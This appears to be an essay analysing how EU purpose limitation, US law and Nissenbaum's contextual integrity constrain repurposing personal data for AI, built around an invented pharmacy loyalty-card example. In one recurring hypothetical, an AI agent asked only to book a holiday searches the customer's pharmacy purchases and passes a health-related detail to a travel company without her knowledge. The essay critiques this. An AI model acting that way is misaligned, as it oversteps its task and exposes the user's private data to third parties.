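# Purpose limitation and contextual integrity as constraints on repurposing data for AI

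## Reusing personal data for AI: the question and the basic terms

Repurposing, also called secondary use, means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. People hand over information to see a doctor, buy shampoo or message a friend, and organisations later use the same records to train AI systems, predict what those people will do, or carry out a task. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, observe that many industrial uses of machine learning rely on repurposed data. One of their examples of beneficial reuse is training software on recordings from voice-operated devices to predict facts about the speaker's health. Not all device owners would welcome this use, and some would be appalled by it.

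Purpose limitation and contextual integrity offer different tests of whether a reuse of personal data is acceptable. Purpose limitation is the rule in European law that organisations must collect personal data for stated purposes and must not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It is now part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Contextual integrity is an ethical theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of its social context. For example, a patient may properly share a fact with a doctor, but it may be improper for the doctor to pass it to an employer. The theory starts from what people in that setting are entitled to expect rather than from the collector's stated purpose.

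### Three kinds of reuse

An invented pharmacy chain runs a loyalty card scheme. Customers scan the card at the till to get a discount, and the chain records what each of them bought, when, and in which shop. Over two years, one customer's record comes to include sun cream, antacids, nicotine patches and blood-sugar test strips. The chain collected this data to run its discount scheme, but three new uses follow. First, the chain trains a shopping chatbot on the purchase records. Second, it computes a health-risk score for each customer and sells the scores to an insurer. Third, the customer asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, calendars and websites) to book her a holiday. The agent has access to her pharmacy account, looks through her purchases, and passes a detail from them to a travel company.

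Salon (1998) reported that Giant Food, a Maryland-based grocery company, had given marketers information about its customers' prescription purchases, and had stopped after the public found out and complained. Reusing personal data can cause unease even when it serves a good cause. Bioethics Today's *Is Public Health Outreach All Sunnyside Up* describes a public health success story that began to feel "a little creepy" once it became clear how much a grocer's loyalty card records, including what a shopper has stopped buying.

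In the chatbot case, the records go into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are right most of the time. Nobody could open the finished chatbot and find a row for the woman with the test strips, but something of her record may survive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone may later be able to extract them. This can happen even if the developer never meant the model to give out facts about anyone. In 2021, Biega and Finck knew of no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable expense and environmental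 impact.

The insurer's score works differently, because the reuse produces a new fact about a particular person. The pharmacy chain inferred that the customer was a health risk, which she had never told it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, compares such inferences to a food chain, in which "higher-order" data feed on "lower-order" data. Her best-known case is the American department store Target, whose analysts worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. She argues that shoppers who accept that a store holds their purchase history may still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects what companies have tended to assume, that if they may hold purchase data, they may also hold whatever they can infer from it.

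The new fact may place a person in a category that did not exist before. Data brokers (companies that trade in profiles of consumers) invented a category named "rural everlasting", which Nissenbaum describes as older, less educated people of low net worth living in the countryside. Membership can affect the prices and offers a person sees. The new fact may also be false. Biega and Finck point out that systems draw wrong inferences when several people share an account. Families often share loyalty cards, so test strips bought on a customer's card may be for the customer's father.

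The holiday booking changes who has the information. The agent gives a travel company a detail that the pharmacy and its customer already knew but the company did not. It can do this without adjusting any weights or inferring anything. No one at the pharmacy decided to send the detail, and although the customer asked for a holiday, she may not know that information about her purchases went with the request.

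Real systems often mix these. To score its customers, the pharmacy would probably first train a model on the records of past customers, so one customer's purchases can end up in the weights of a model that scores a different customer. The EDPB notes that models trained on personal data are often used to draw inferences about other people.

### The basic terms of data protection law

Most of the GDPR's definitions are in Article 4, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes in *CHAPTER I*. Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and that person is the data subject. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that this definition covers public and harmless information as well as secrets, and tracking cookies and internet addresses as well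 as names. A loyalty-card number also qualifies. "Processing" includes practically anything one can do with data, from collecting to erasing.

The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The pharmacy chain is a controller, and a cloud company that stores its records on instruction is a processor. The insurer is a controller too once it has bought the scores and decides what to do with them. Computing the scores is "profiling", the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health or economic situation. The travel company is a "recipient", which means anyone to whom a controller discloses data, with an exception for some public authorities.

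The GDPR does not apply to what a natural person does in the course of a purely personal or household activity, and booking one's own holiday seems to be an example. But the exemption covers only natural persons, so a company that runs the agent cannot rely on it.

Any use of personal data also needs a legal basis. Hoofnagle and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where organisations may generally collect and use data unless some law forbids it. Article 6(1), in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, contains six bases:

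- the data subject's consent;
- a contract with the data subject that makes the use necessary;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
- someone's vital interests;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- legitimate interests.

Legitimate interests matter most for AI companies that do not want to ask everyone for consent. The EDPB sets out three steps for relying on them. First, the controller must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users. Second, the use must be necessary for that interest, so it fails if a less intrusive method would work. Third, the interests and rights of the data subjects must not outweigh the controller's interest. People's reasonable expectations count here, and the EDPB says regulators should consider, among other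 things, the setting in which the controller collected the data and whether people know their data are online.

Having a legal basis and satisfying purpose limitation are separate requirements. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that the GDPR's general principles, including purpose limitation, still bind a controller even after someone has consented.

For some data a legal basis is not enough. Special category data are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership, together with genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits their use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or the data subject's having manifestly made the data public. Purchases of sun cream are presumably not health data, but purchases of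 blood sugar test strips may well be, since "data concerning health" includes anything that reveals a person's health status. The prohibition can also extend to ordinary data collected together with sensitive data. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, that if data are collected in bulk, the items cannot be separated at the time of collection and even one of them is sensitive, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

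Organisations often hope to avoid these rules by de-identifying data, that is, by removing direct identifiers such as names. If the pharmacy replaces names with codes and keeps the key in a separate place, it has only pseudonymised the records, and they are still personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but data are anonymous only if no one can be identified by any means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. Biega and Finck think perfect anonymisation is often infeasible. The EDPB declined to treat all trained models as anonymous. It left regulators to decide case by case whether the chance of getting personal data about people in the training data out of the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

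### Where the two ideas come from

Purpose limitation is older than the internet. In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) began to study how computers were changing record-keeping. After hearing more than a hundred witnesses, the committee concluded in its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, that it was becoming much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems. One case of repurposing it considered was the Social Security number, which was gradually becoming an all-purpose identifier. The committee proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles, the third of which requires that individuals have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

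The United States applied these principles in earnest only to government, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and to credit reporting. According to Hoofnagle and colleagues, Europe adopted and expanded them, and applied them to both business and government.

The wording also loosened in 1980, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted privacy guidelines under which a collector should specify its purposes no later than the time of collection. This half of the idea is called purpose specification. Later uses should keep to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them, which the collector should specify at each change. Any other use needs consent or the authority of law. The phrase "not incompatible" allows some new purposes without consent, whereas the 1973 principle required the individual's consent for every new purpose.

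By 1990 the European Commission feared that diverging national laws would hinder trade within the single market, and after five years of negotiation the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive in 1995. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights followed in 2000 and became binding in 2009. Article 8 of the Charter makes data protection a right in itself and requires fair processing "for specified purposes" on the basis of consent or some other legitimate basis in law. The GDPR, which replaced the Directive, requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a manner incompatible with those purposes.

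Some writers thought purpose limitation was a mistake in an age of big data. Biega and Finck quote Moerel and Prins, who argued in 2016 that it "will have to be abandoned", and Voss and Padova, who argued that innovation requires processing data without a predetermined purpose. Biega and Finck reply that the principle still helps to manage real risks, and that its practical problems come largely from weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance. They also collect evidence that adding more data often brings diminishing returns. This is good evidence that systems could work with less data, but much weaker evidence that they could work without repurposed data, which was the critics' concern.

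Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, set out to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where older theories of privacy had trouble finding any wrong. Her hard cases included shopper cards. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of life have their own principles of justice, and argued that each social context has its own norms for information. Some norms govern which information is appropriate to reveal. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient, who appropriately discusses a physical condition with a doctor, but not a salary. Other norms govern distribution, or where the information may go next.

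Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context* developed this into a full theory, which describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and the terms on which it passes. In a passage quoted in Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, the book describes the right to privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", in contrast to secrecy or control. Many people would be untroubled if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

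Nissenbaum has criticized the tradition that began in 1973. In her 2019 article, she describes the original code as largely procedural because it prescribes steps for collectors to follow. She wants substantive norms about which flows are right. Her criticism fits the third principle of 1973 well, since consent alone satisfies it. It fits the GDPR less well, because a controller that wants to reuse data without consent must consider, among other factors, the context in which it collected the data.

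## The legal test: when a new purpose is compatible with the old one

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, requires controllers to specify their purposes when they collect data and to avoid incompatible uses later. The second duty depends on the first, since nobody can compare a new purpose with one the controller never properly stated.

A purpose must be specified, explicit and legitimate. CNIL, the French data protection authority, takes "specified" to mean that the controller defines the purpose as soon as the project starts, and "explicit" to mean that people can know and understand it. A purpose is legitimate if it fits the organisation's tasks. The purpose also determines how much data the controller needs, how long it may keep them and what it must tell people, so a vague purpose weakens those duties.

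The fullest official account of both duties is the 2013 opinion on purpose limitation by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The Working Party thought that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. The law uses a double negative ("not incompatible"), as do the 1980 OECD guidelines, and the Working Party inferred from this wording that the legislature meant to leave some flexibility.

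### The five factors

Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither consent nor a specific law behind it:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the data subjects and the controller;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are special category data or concern criminal convictions;
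- the possible consequences for the data subjects;
- appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list follows the Working Party's opinion closely, except that the opinion treated the nature of the data and the consequences as one factor. The list is open-ended and assigns no weights. Good safeguards can presumably make up for a weak link between the purposes, but the GDPR does not indicate how weak the link may be.

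The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this question in *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in October 2022. After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its residential customers into a test database to find and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. About eighteen months later, an ethical hacker told the company he had accessed the personal data of about 322,000 people, and the Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints. Digi challenged the decision, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether making the copy had breached purpose limitation.

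The Court held that the Article 6(4) factors reflect the need for a specific, logical and "sufficiently close" link between the purposes, and that they keep later uses within what customers can legitimately expect. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court but indicated that Digi's purposes had such a link. Errors in a subscriber database can harm the service that subscribers pay for, so correcting them is closely tied to performing the contract. The Court applied the separate rule on storage to Digi's keeping the copy after the tests.

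*Digi* is a fairly easy case, because the second use served the same customers under the same contract. A provider that trained a model on its fault logs to predict outages could make a similar argument. That argument would be harder to make for a model it meant to sell to other companies. The ruling also seems to make the link between the purposes more important. Article 6(4) lists the link as one of five factors, whereas the Court describes the factors together as expressing the need for a link.

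Machine learning often reuses the same data several times, so it can be unclear which earlier purpose a new one must be compared with. Suppose a shop collects addresses for delivery, uses them to train a recommendation system, and later uses them to train a pricing model. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, argue that the shop must compare the pricing model with delivery, not with the recommendation system. Both articles refer to the purposes for which the data "have been collected" or "were collected". If a controller could compare each new purpose with the previous one, it could eventually reach any purpose through a series of small changes. The argument is persuasive and makes the test considerably stricter for data that has been reused many times.

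### Consent, statute and research

A controller can avoid the compatibility test in three ways. The most obvious is to get the data subject's consent, which can permit even an incompatible purpose but must be specific and informed to be valid. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that a company exploring its data for unknown correlations can tell people enough to meet that standard. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a chapter of a training course for data protection professionals, adds the problems of scale and unequal power. Large systems may need data from millions of people, and a student whose university asks for consent may agree for fear of being singled out.

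An EU or national law can also authorise the new purpose if it is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests listed in Article 23, such as national security, the prosecution of crime or public health. This route matters to governments, but Funta and Kohlenz point out that better marketing is hardly one of these interests.

Under Article 5(1)(b), further use for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB reads this as a presumption that exempts researchers from the compatibility test, and that the EDPB gives six indicative factors for deciding what counts as scientific research.

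An AI company may therefore have a lot of money at stake in whether training a model counts as "research". CNIL is willing to assume a research purpose for a university or a publicly funded project. For private organisations without public funding, it generally expects the work to meet all five of these criteria: it should aim at new results, rest on original and non-obvious ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a planned scientific method, and produce results that others can reproduce or transfer. One of its examples is a system built to show that machine learning can work with less training data, as part of a documented study meant for publication. An ordinary product would have difficulty meeting these criteria, particularly if the company keeps its methods secret.

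The exception for statistics may fit AI better, since training extracts general patterns from many records, but the GDPR's preamble assumes that nobody will use the results to support decisions about particular people. Funta and Kohlenz note that sales systems are valuable because they support such decisions. A pharmacy that counts how many customers buy antacids in December is doing statistics, but if it uses the count to decide what to offer a particular customer, the exception probably no longer applies.

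### Whether a compatible reuse needs its own legal basis

Even if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the controller may still need one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) for the new use. The GDPR's text supports two readings on this point. Under Recital 50, a paragraph of the preamble, a compatible purpose requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". On this reading, the legal basis for the original collection also covers the reuse.

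Funta and Kohlenz take the opposite view and say the supervisory authorities do too. They hold that Article 6(4) only determines whether a change of purpose is acceptable and does not by itself permit any processing. They rely mainly on Article 8(2) of the EU Charter, which requires both specified purposes and either consent or another legitimate basis in law. The Working Party had also treated the two requirements as cumulative in 2013, under the old Directive. Article 6(1) makes processing lawful only if one of its six bases applies, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Some German commentators go further and regard the sentence in Recital 50 as a leftover from an earlier draft.

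The disagreement can affect whether people have a right to object to the reuse. Suppose a shop collected order data because it needed them to perform a contract. Delivering the orders does not require training a chatbot on them, so if the training needs its own legal basis, the contract cannot provide it. The shop would have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires a balancing exercise, and the GDPR would give customers a right to object. If the training inherits the contract as its basis, customers do not have that right.

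The cumulative reading seems better because the compatibility test and the balancing exercise can give different results. A use may be close to the original purpose but unnecessary for any legitimate interest, or it may serve a weighty interest but be unrelated to why the controller collected the data. Critics can fairly object that this reading makes Recital 50 pointless and requires controllers to weigh much the same things twice, since expectations, sensitivity, consequences and safeguards also appear in the balancing exercise.

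### How specific "AI training" must be

Funta and Kohlenz argue that "machine learning" is not a specific enough purpose, because it names a method and people can't foresee from it what will happen to their data. Regulators broadly agree, and CNIL gives the most concrete guidance on what to write instead.

CNIL first considers whether the developer already knows how people will use the system. If so, the purpose of training follows the purpose of use. An organisation has a sufficiently specific purpose if it collects photographs of passengers on trains to train an algorithm that measures how crowded the trains are. For general-purpose systems, CNIL requires the stated purpose to include both the type of system and the capabilities that the developer can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" fails because it omits the capabilities, and "Development and improvement of an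 AI system" omits both. CNIL accepts the development of a large language model able to answer questions, generate text and computer code, translate, summarise, correct, classify and analyse sentiment.

That last example shows how broadly the standard allows a purpose to be described. A reader learns what kind of system her data will help build but not how it will be used, because a system with those abilities can draft a love letter or screen job applicants. CNIL recommends, as good practice only, that developers also name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions they have excluded by design and the conditions of use.

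Regulators differ more over whether training and use are one purpose or several. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions under a parallel regulation, wants a defined purpose for each stage. Its example is a language model that is trained on public sources to handle text in general, fine-tuned (trained further for a narrower task) on old recruitment files, and then used in a personnel department. The EDPS counts three purposes there, each with its own data and risks. CNIL also analyses development and deployment separately, but lets the purpose of one settle the purpose of the other when the use is known. The EDPB's 2024 opinion leaves regulators to decide case by case whether development and deployment have separate purposes.

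The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) confirm that purpose limitation applies to web scraping, the largest source of training data. Scraping means extracting information from websites with automated tools. The guidelines cover private companies that scrape outside sources to train generative AI or obtain a dataset that someone else has scraped. The Board adopted the draft in July 2026, and the public consultation ran until 30 October.

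The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping add little on how to apply the compatibility test. According to Secure Privacy's *EDPB Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026), they restate Article 5(1)(b) and refer to the EDPB's 2024 opinion for the rest. The EDPS, citing that opinion, asks developers to state the type of model, its expected functions and any other context they already know. But the opinion expressly excluded the compatibility of purposes from its scope, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes, so these documents help developers word a purpose but give them almost no help in comparing a new purpose with the old one.

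Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that, under the draft, developers of models whose end use is still open should refer to the objective of development, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific, and whether it is for the organisation itself or for a third party. This advice concerns the legitimate interest, though it is easy to misread as advice about the purpose. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) defines the purpose as the specific reason for using the data, and the interest as the broader benefit that someone hopes to gain. "Commercial development for outside customers" may describe an interest, but it would fail CNIL's test for a purpose.

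The compatibility test may matter little for scraped data. A company that scrapes blogs to train a model collects the posts for training from the start, so it can say that its purpose never changed. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the difference between people's purpose in publishing information and the scraper's purpose in using it counts in the data subjects' favor in the balancing exercise for legitimate interests. A platform that trains on its own users' posts is in a different position because it first collected them to run the platform. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had to consider Article 6(4) when it ruled on such a plan by Meta in 2025. It is odd that a platform has to face this test when a scraper with no relationship to the users may avoid it.

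### The pharmacy's three reuses

The pharmacy chain collected records of its customers' purchases to run a discount scheme. Its chatbot has some link with that purpose, since both involve selling to the same people, but the scheme doesn't need a language model to calculate discounts. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* suggests asking what the trained model is for. Using credit records to train a credit-scoring system is justifiable in principle, but using them to train a general-purpose model is less so. By that standard, a tool that helps cardholders find offers would be closer to the original purpose than a chatbot the chain licenses to other shops.

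The context counts against the chain, though perhaps not heavily. CNIL discusses an online coaching service that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on conversations between clients and coaches. It concludes that the clients expect confidentiality and that the service needs their consent. A purchase at a till is less intimate than a coaching session, but people do expect some discretion from a pharmacy. The nature of the data is a bigger problem, because test strips and nicotine patches point to a person's health. The consequences for any one customer are probably small unless the model reproduces parts of her record. The reuse would have a fair chance of passing if the chain adopted safeguards by removing medical products, replacing card numbers with codes and testing the model for leaks, but it would probably fail if the medical purchases stayed in. Even if it passed, the chain would need an exception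 under Article 9 to use any health data, and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests.

The health-risk score does badly on every factor. Pricing insurance has no close link with giving discounts. The customer dealt with a shop and had no reason to expect her data to reach an insurer, whose interests may be opposed to hers. The score estimates her health even if every purchase behind it was innocuous, and she may pay a higher premium or lose the policy because of it. Pseudonymisation cannot help much, because the insurer needs to know which customer the score belongs to. The Working Party addressed this kind of case in its 2013 opinion. It distinguished organisations that look for general trends from those that want to predict individual customers' behaviour and act on the prediction. It thought the second group would almost always need opt-in consent.

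For the travel booking, it is hard to say whose purposes to compare. The pharmacy gives the customer access to her own account as an ordinary part of running the account. The customer is planning a holiday, a household activity outside the GDPR. That leaves the company that operates the AI agent, assuming it is a controller. It could argue that it collected the purchase history to book the holiday and passed on a detail for the same purpose. If so, the purpose did not change and Article 6(4) does not apply.

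The disclosure seems to do poorly on the compatibility test if the booking is compared with the discount scheme instead. The two are unrelated, the customer asked only for a hotel, the detail may concern her health, and the travel company could keep it or act on it. The obvious safeguard would be to have the agent ask her before sending anything from the pharmacy account. But the operator's argument has some merit, and a regulator might find it easier to rely on data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data it needs, since booking a hotel does not require information about antacids.

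### The American standards

For American companies, the main substitute for Article 5(1)(b) is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

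When a company repurposes data, the rule against deception holds it to its promises. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information without their consent, then rented it to marketers. It later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it already held. The FTC alleged that the broken promise was deceptive and that the retroactive change was unfair. In February 2024 its staff applied the same point to AI, warning companies against quietly amending their terms to train on customers' data.

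The FTC has a harder case against a company that never promised anything. It would have to show that the reuse was unfair, which requires a substantial injury. The pharmacy's chatbot probably would not qualify, but its score might, since customers cannot avoid a higher premium that comes from a number they have never heard of.

California law is much closer to Europe's. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under regulations in force since 2023, the purpose of collection must be consistent with what the consumer reasonably expects. Those expectations depend on factors including the consumer's relationship with the business, the type of information, its source, how clearly the business disclosed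 the purpose, and whether the involvement of other companies is apparent. Whether a further purpose is compatible depends on how strongly it is linked to those expectations. In the regulations' examples, the link is strong when a business uses information to repair errors in the service that the consumer asked for, which is nearly the situation in *Digi*. The link is weak when a cloud storage company uses its customers' information to develop an unrelated face recognition service. A business needs consent for any use that fails this standard.

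California's test thus starts with what the consumer expects, and the company's stated purpose is only evidence of that expectation. Under the GDPR, the test starts with the controller's stated purpose, and expectations come in later.

### Whether the rule can fit machine learning

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that purpose limitation conflicts with large-scale data analysis. Analysts look for patterns nobody suspected, so neither the company nor its customers can know at the time of collection what the data will be useful for. To comply, a company would have to tell people about uses it has not yet imagined and then make sure it does not go beyond them. Zarsky expected that many of the GDPR's provisions would either quickly become irrelevant or push analysis into less efficient forms.

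The problem with this argument is that a company may know how it will use the patterns it finds without knowing in advance what they will be. The pharmacy cannot say in advance whether antacids predict heart trouble, but it knows that it is building a health-risk score for an insurer. Purpose limitation requires it to state that use, not what it will find. The objection is therefore much weaker than it first appears for most systems built for a particular job.

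It has more force for general-purpose models, whose developers often do not know the eventual use. Biega and Finck reply that companies can implement the principle in practice, but this helps only partly here. They concede that it is hard to assess the implications of processing at the outset, because systems can infer facts that nobody put into the data. Some of their technical evidence does bear on repurposing. They describe search systems in which a person's detailed history stays on her own device and the provider receives only broad topics of interest. The provider can still personalise her results, but has far less data to repurpose later.

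Recent writing shows that the difficulty persists in a different form. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's critique of the scraping guidelines, argues that the GDPR assumes a controller knows what it collects, from whom and why. That assumption fails for untargeted crawling, in which software follows links without fixed limits. The guidelines acknowledge this problem but still ask for precise criteria before collection. The critique concludes that compliance amounts in substance to "a defensible record of diligence". Funta and Kohlenz are more hopeful and think that sales systems can comply if companies identify changes of purpose early, keep training separate from use and document each comparison. Their study analyses legal doctrine and does not examine whether companies do any of this.

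In *Updating purpose limitation for AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier worry that purpose limitation covers too little. Researchers might train a model on patients' data to detect a psychiatric illness, and someone else might later use the model to screen job applicants. If the model contains no personal data, purpose limitation does not restrict the employer's use of it. The EDPB's opinion partly confirms this gap. The Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymised model when doing so involves no personal data. The GDPR would still cover the employer's use of the applicants' own data, but what the patients had agreed to would no longer matter. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation to models.

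Nine years later, Zarsky's forecast looks about half right. The principle is still in force, but regulators have made it workable for general-purpose AI largely by applying it less strictly, accepting purposes as broad as CNIL's example of a language model.

Controllers write their own purposes and carry out their own compatibility assessments, which a regulator may never see. This weakness in the test is older than AI. In 2013 the Working Party warned that a purely formal comparison of written purposes would encourage companies to draft them in legalistic ways that leave room for later uses, and it preferred to ask how people would understand the purpose in context. But either comparison is required only when the purpose changes. Before it issues its first card, the pharmacy chain could print on the application form that it will use purchase data to run the discount scheme and to develop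 a language model that can answer questions, recommend products and summarise customers' needs. That sentence names a type of system and its capabilities, much as CNIL requires. The chain would still need a legal basis and an exception for health data, but it could train its chatbot without having to apply the five factors.

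## Contextual integrity: judging whether information flows as it should

The pharmacy chain could get around the compatibility test by stating a broader purpose on its application form. This would achieve little under contextual integrity, because the standard is what people may properly expect of a pharmacy, and a sentence on a form rarely changes those expectations.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory has no presumption against sharing. Tax authorities require people to report their earnings, and landlords expect to see a tenant's finances. Nissenbaum counts neither as a loss of privacy, because the information goes where it should. She thinks people who talk about trading privacy for security or convenience assume that privacy means secrecy, so that every useful disclosure reduces it.

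### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A social context is a sphere of life such as healthcare, education or commerce. Healthcare, for example, has its own roles (physicians, patients), activities (examinations, blood tests), kinds of information (symptoms, diagnoses) and ends (relieving pain, curing disease). Nissenbaum admits that she used to give ends too little emphasis, and she now holds that they define a context. People also argue most about ends. Two doctors may agree that healthcare exists to fight disease and still disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure.

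A context depends on what people are doing, not where they are. A hospital's gift shop belongs to the context of commerce, and a doctor who takes a patient's call at home is still practising medicine.

A context's norms for information include laws and also customs that nobody has written down, like the one a person breaks by repeating the details of a friend's troubled marriage. A fully stated norm specifies five parameters:

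- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information passes.

Contextual integrity describes the people involved by their roles. A norm about doctors applies to a doctor because of her training and obligations, whoever she is. The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter, though consent is one example. Others are confidentiality, notice, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to answer a common defence of street cameras, that anyone walking past could see the same thing. People in the street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera.

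A description that leaves out a parameter can hide an important change in the information flow. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, argue that such omissions have made it easy for data brokers to justify compiling dossiers from public records. They make the same criticism of OpenAI and the face recognition company Clearview AI, which have defended their practices by saying they collect only "publicly available" data. That phrase does not specify who receives the information or on what terms.

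In the pharmacy example, the parameters take these values:

| Parameter | Purchase with the loyalty card | Training the chatbot | Selling the health-risk score | Booking the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Sender | Customer | Pharmacy chain | Pharmacy chain | AI agent, for the customer |
| Recipient | Pharmacy chain | Pharmacy chain | Insurer | Travel company |
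| Type of information | Purchases | Purchases | Estimate of her health | A detail from her purchases |
| Transmission principle | In return for a discount, with some discretion | Unclear | Sale, without her knowledge | Without her knowledge |

### Evaluating a new flow

An evaluator first describes the new flow using all five parameters, then compares it with the norm that already governs such information. If the flow breaks the norm, the evaluator presumes it is wrong unless a good enough argument shows otherwise. To decide whether such an argument exists, she weighs the old practice against the new one at three levels: the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context.

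The sale of the health-risk score clearly breaks a norm, since most people would object if a pharmacist told an insurer which customers bought nicotine patches. The sale differs from an ordinary pharmacy purchase in its recipient, type of information and transmission principle, so the presumption is against it. Nissenbaum presumes this because an established norm usually represents a settled compromise among many interests, and whoever departs from it should have to justify doing so.

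The chain could argue that it gains revenue, the insurer prices its policies better, and healthy customers may pay less. But other customers pay more, some of them because their scores are wrong. The practice also looks unfair because these customers have no chance to dispute their scores.

Many privacy debates only weigh one side's interests and values against the other's. Nissenbaum also considers the purposes of the context. In her example of medical confidentiality, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Similarly, a smoker who learns that buying nicotine patches at the pharmacy raises her insurance premium may pay in cash, which does no harm, or decide not to buy them. If enough customers go without them, the sale of scores damages healthcare, even for people who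 don't mind what the insurer knows.

The ends of a context can also weigh against the data subject's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes have to share information about patients against the patients' wishes, so that public health officials can trace an infection or a toxic chemical. By that reasoning, the pharmacy could perhaps report a sudden rise in purchases of diarrhoea medicine to a health authority looking for contaminated food, even though no customer had agreed.

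Applying the compatibility test to the holiday booking raised the question of whose purposes to compare, which contextual integrity avoids. A travel company normally receives names, dates and a budget, and it learns about a traveller's health only if she brings it up. The agent broke that norm, whoever the controller was. The same health detail might be appropriate in another request, for instance if she had asked for a room with a fridge for her insulin. A sensible norm for agents would probably let her decide whether to share it.

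### When a company reuses data it already holds

The chatbot is harder to judge because the five parameters describe a transfer from one party to another, and the chain's own engineers may train the model on the chain's own computers. The recipient is then the same company, and the type of information has not changed. If no information has flowed, it isn't obvious that the theory applies. This could be a large gap, since shops and platforms already hold much of the data they would like to train on.

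One response is to look for a flow inside the company. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) takes this approach to chatbot companies that refer users' conversations to the police. It divides the process into five stages, including the step from the company to its own automated detection system, where the purpose shifts from generating responses to identifying risks. By the same reasoning, the purchase records flow from the people who run the discount scheme to the people who build chatbots. Nissenbaum's emphasis on roles partly supports this. But companies draw their internal boundaries as they like, and a small firm in which one person did both jobs would have no flow to examine. If the finished chatbot repeated a customer's purchases to a stranger, the stranger would be a new recipient, but the chatbot can also learn from those purchases without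 repeating them.

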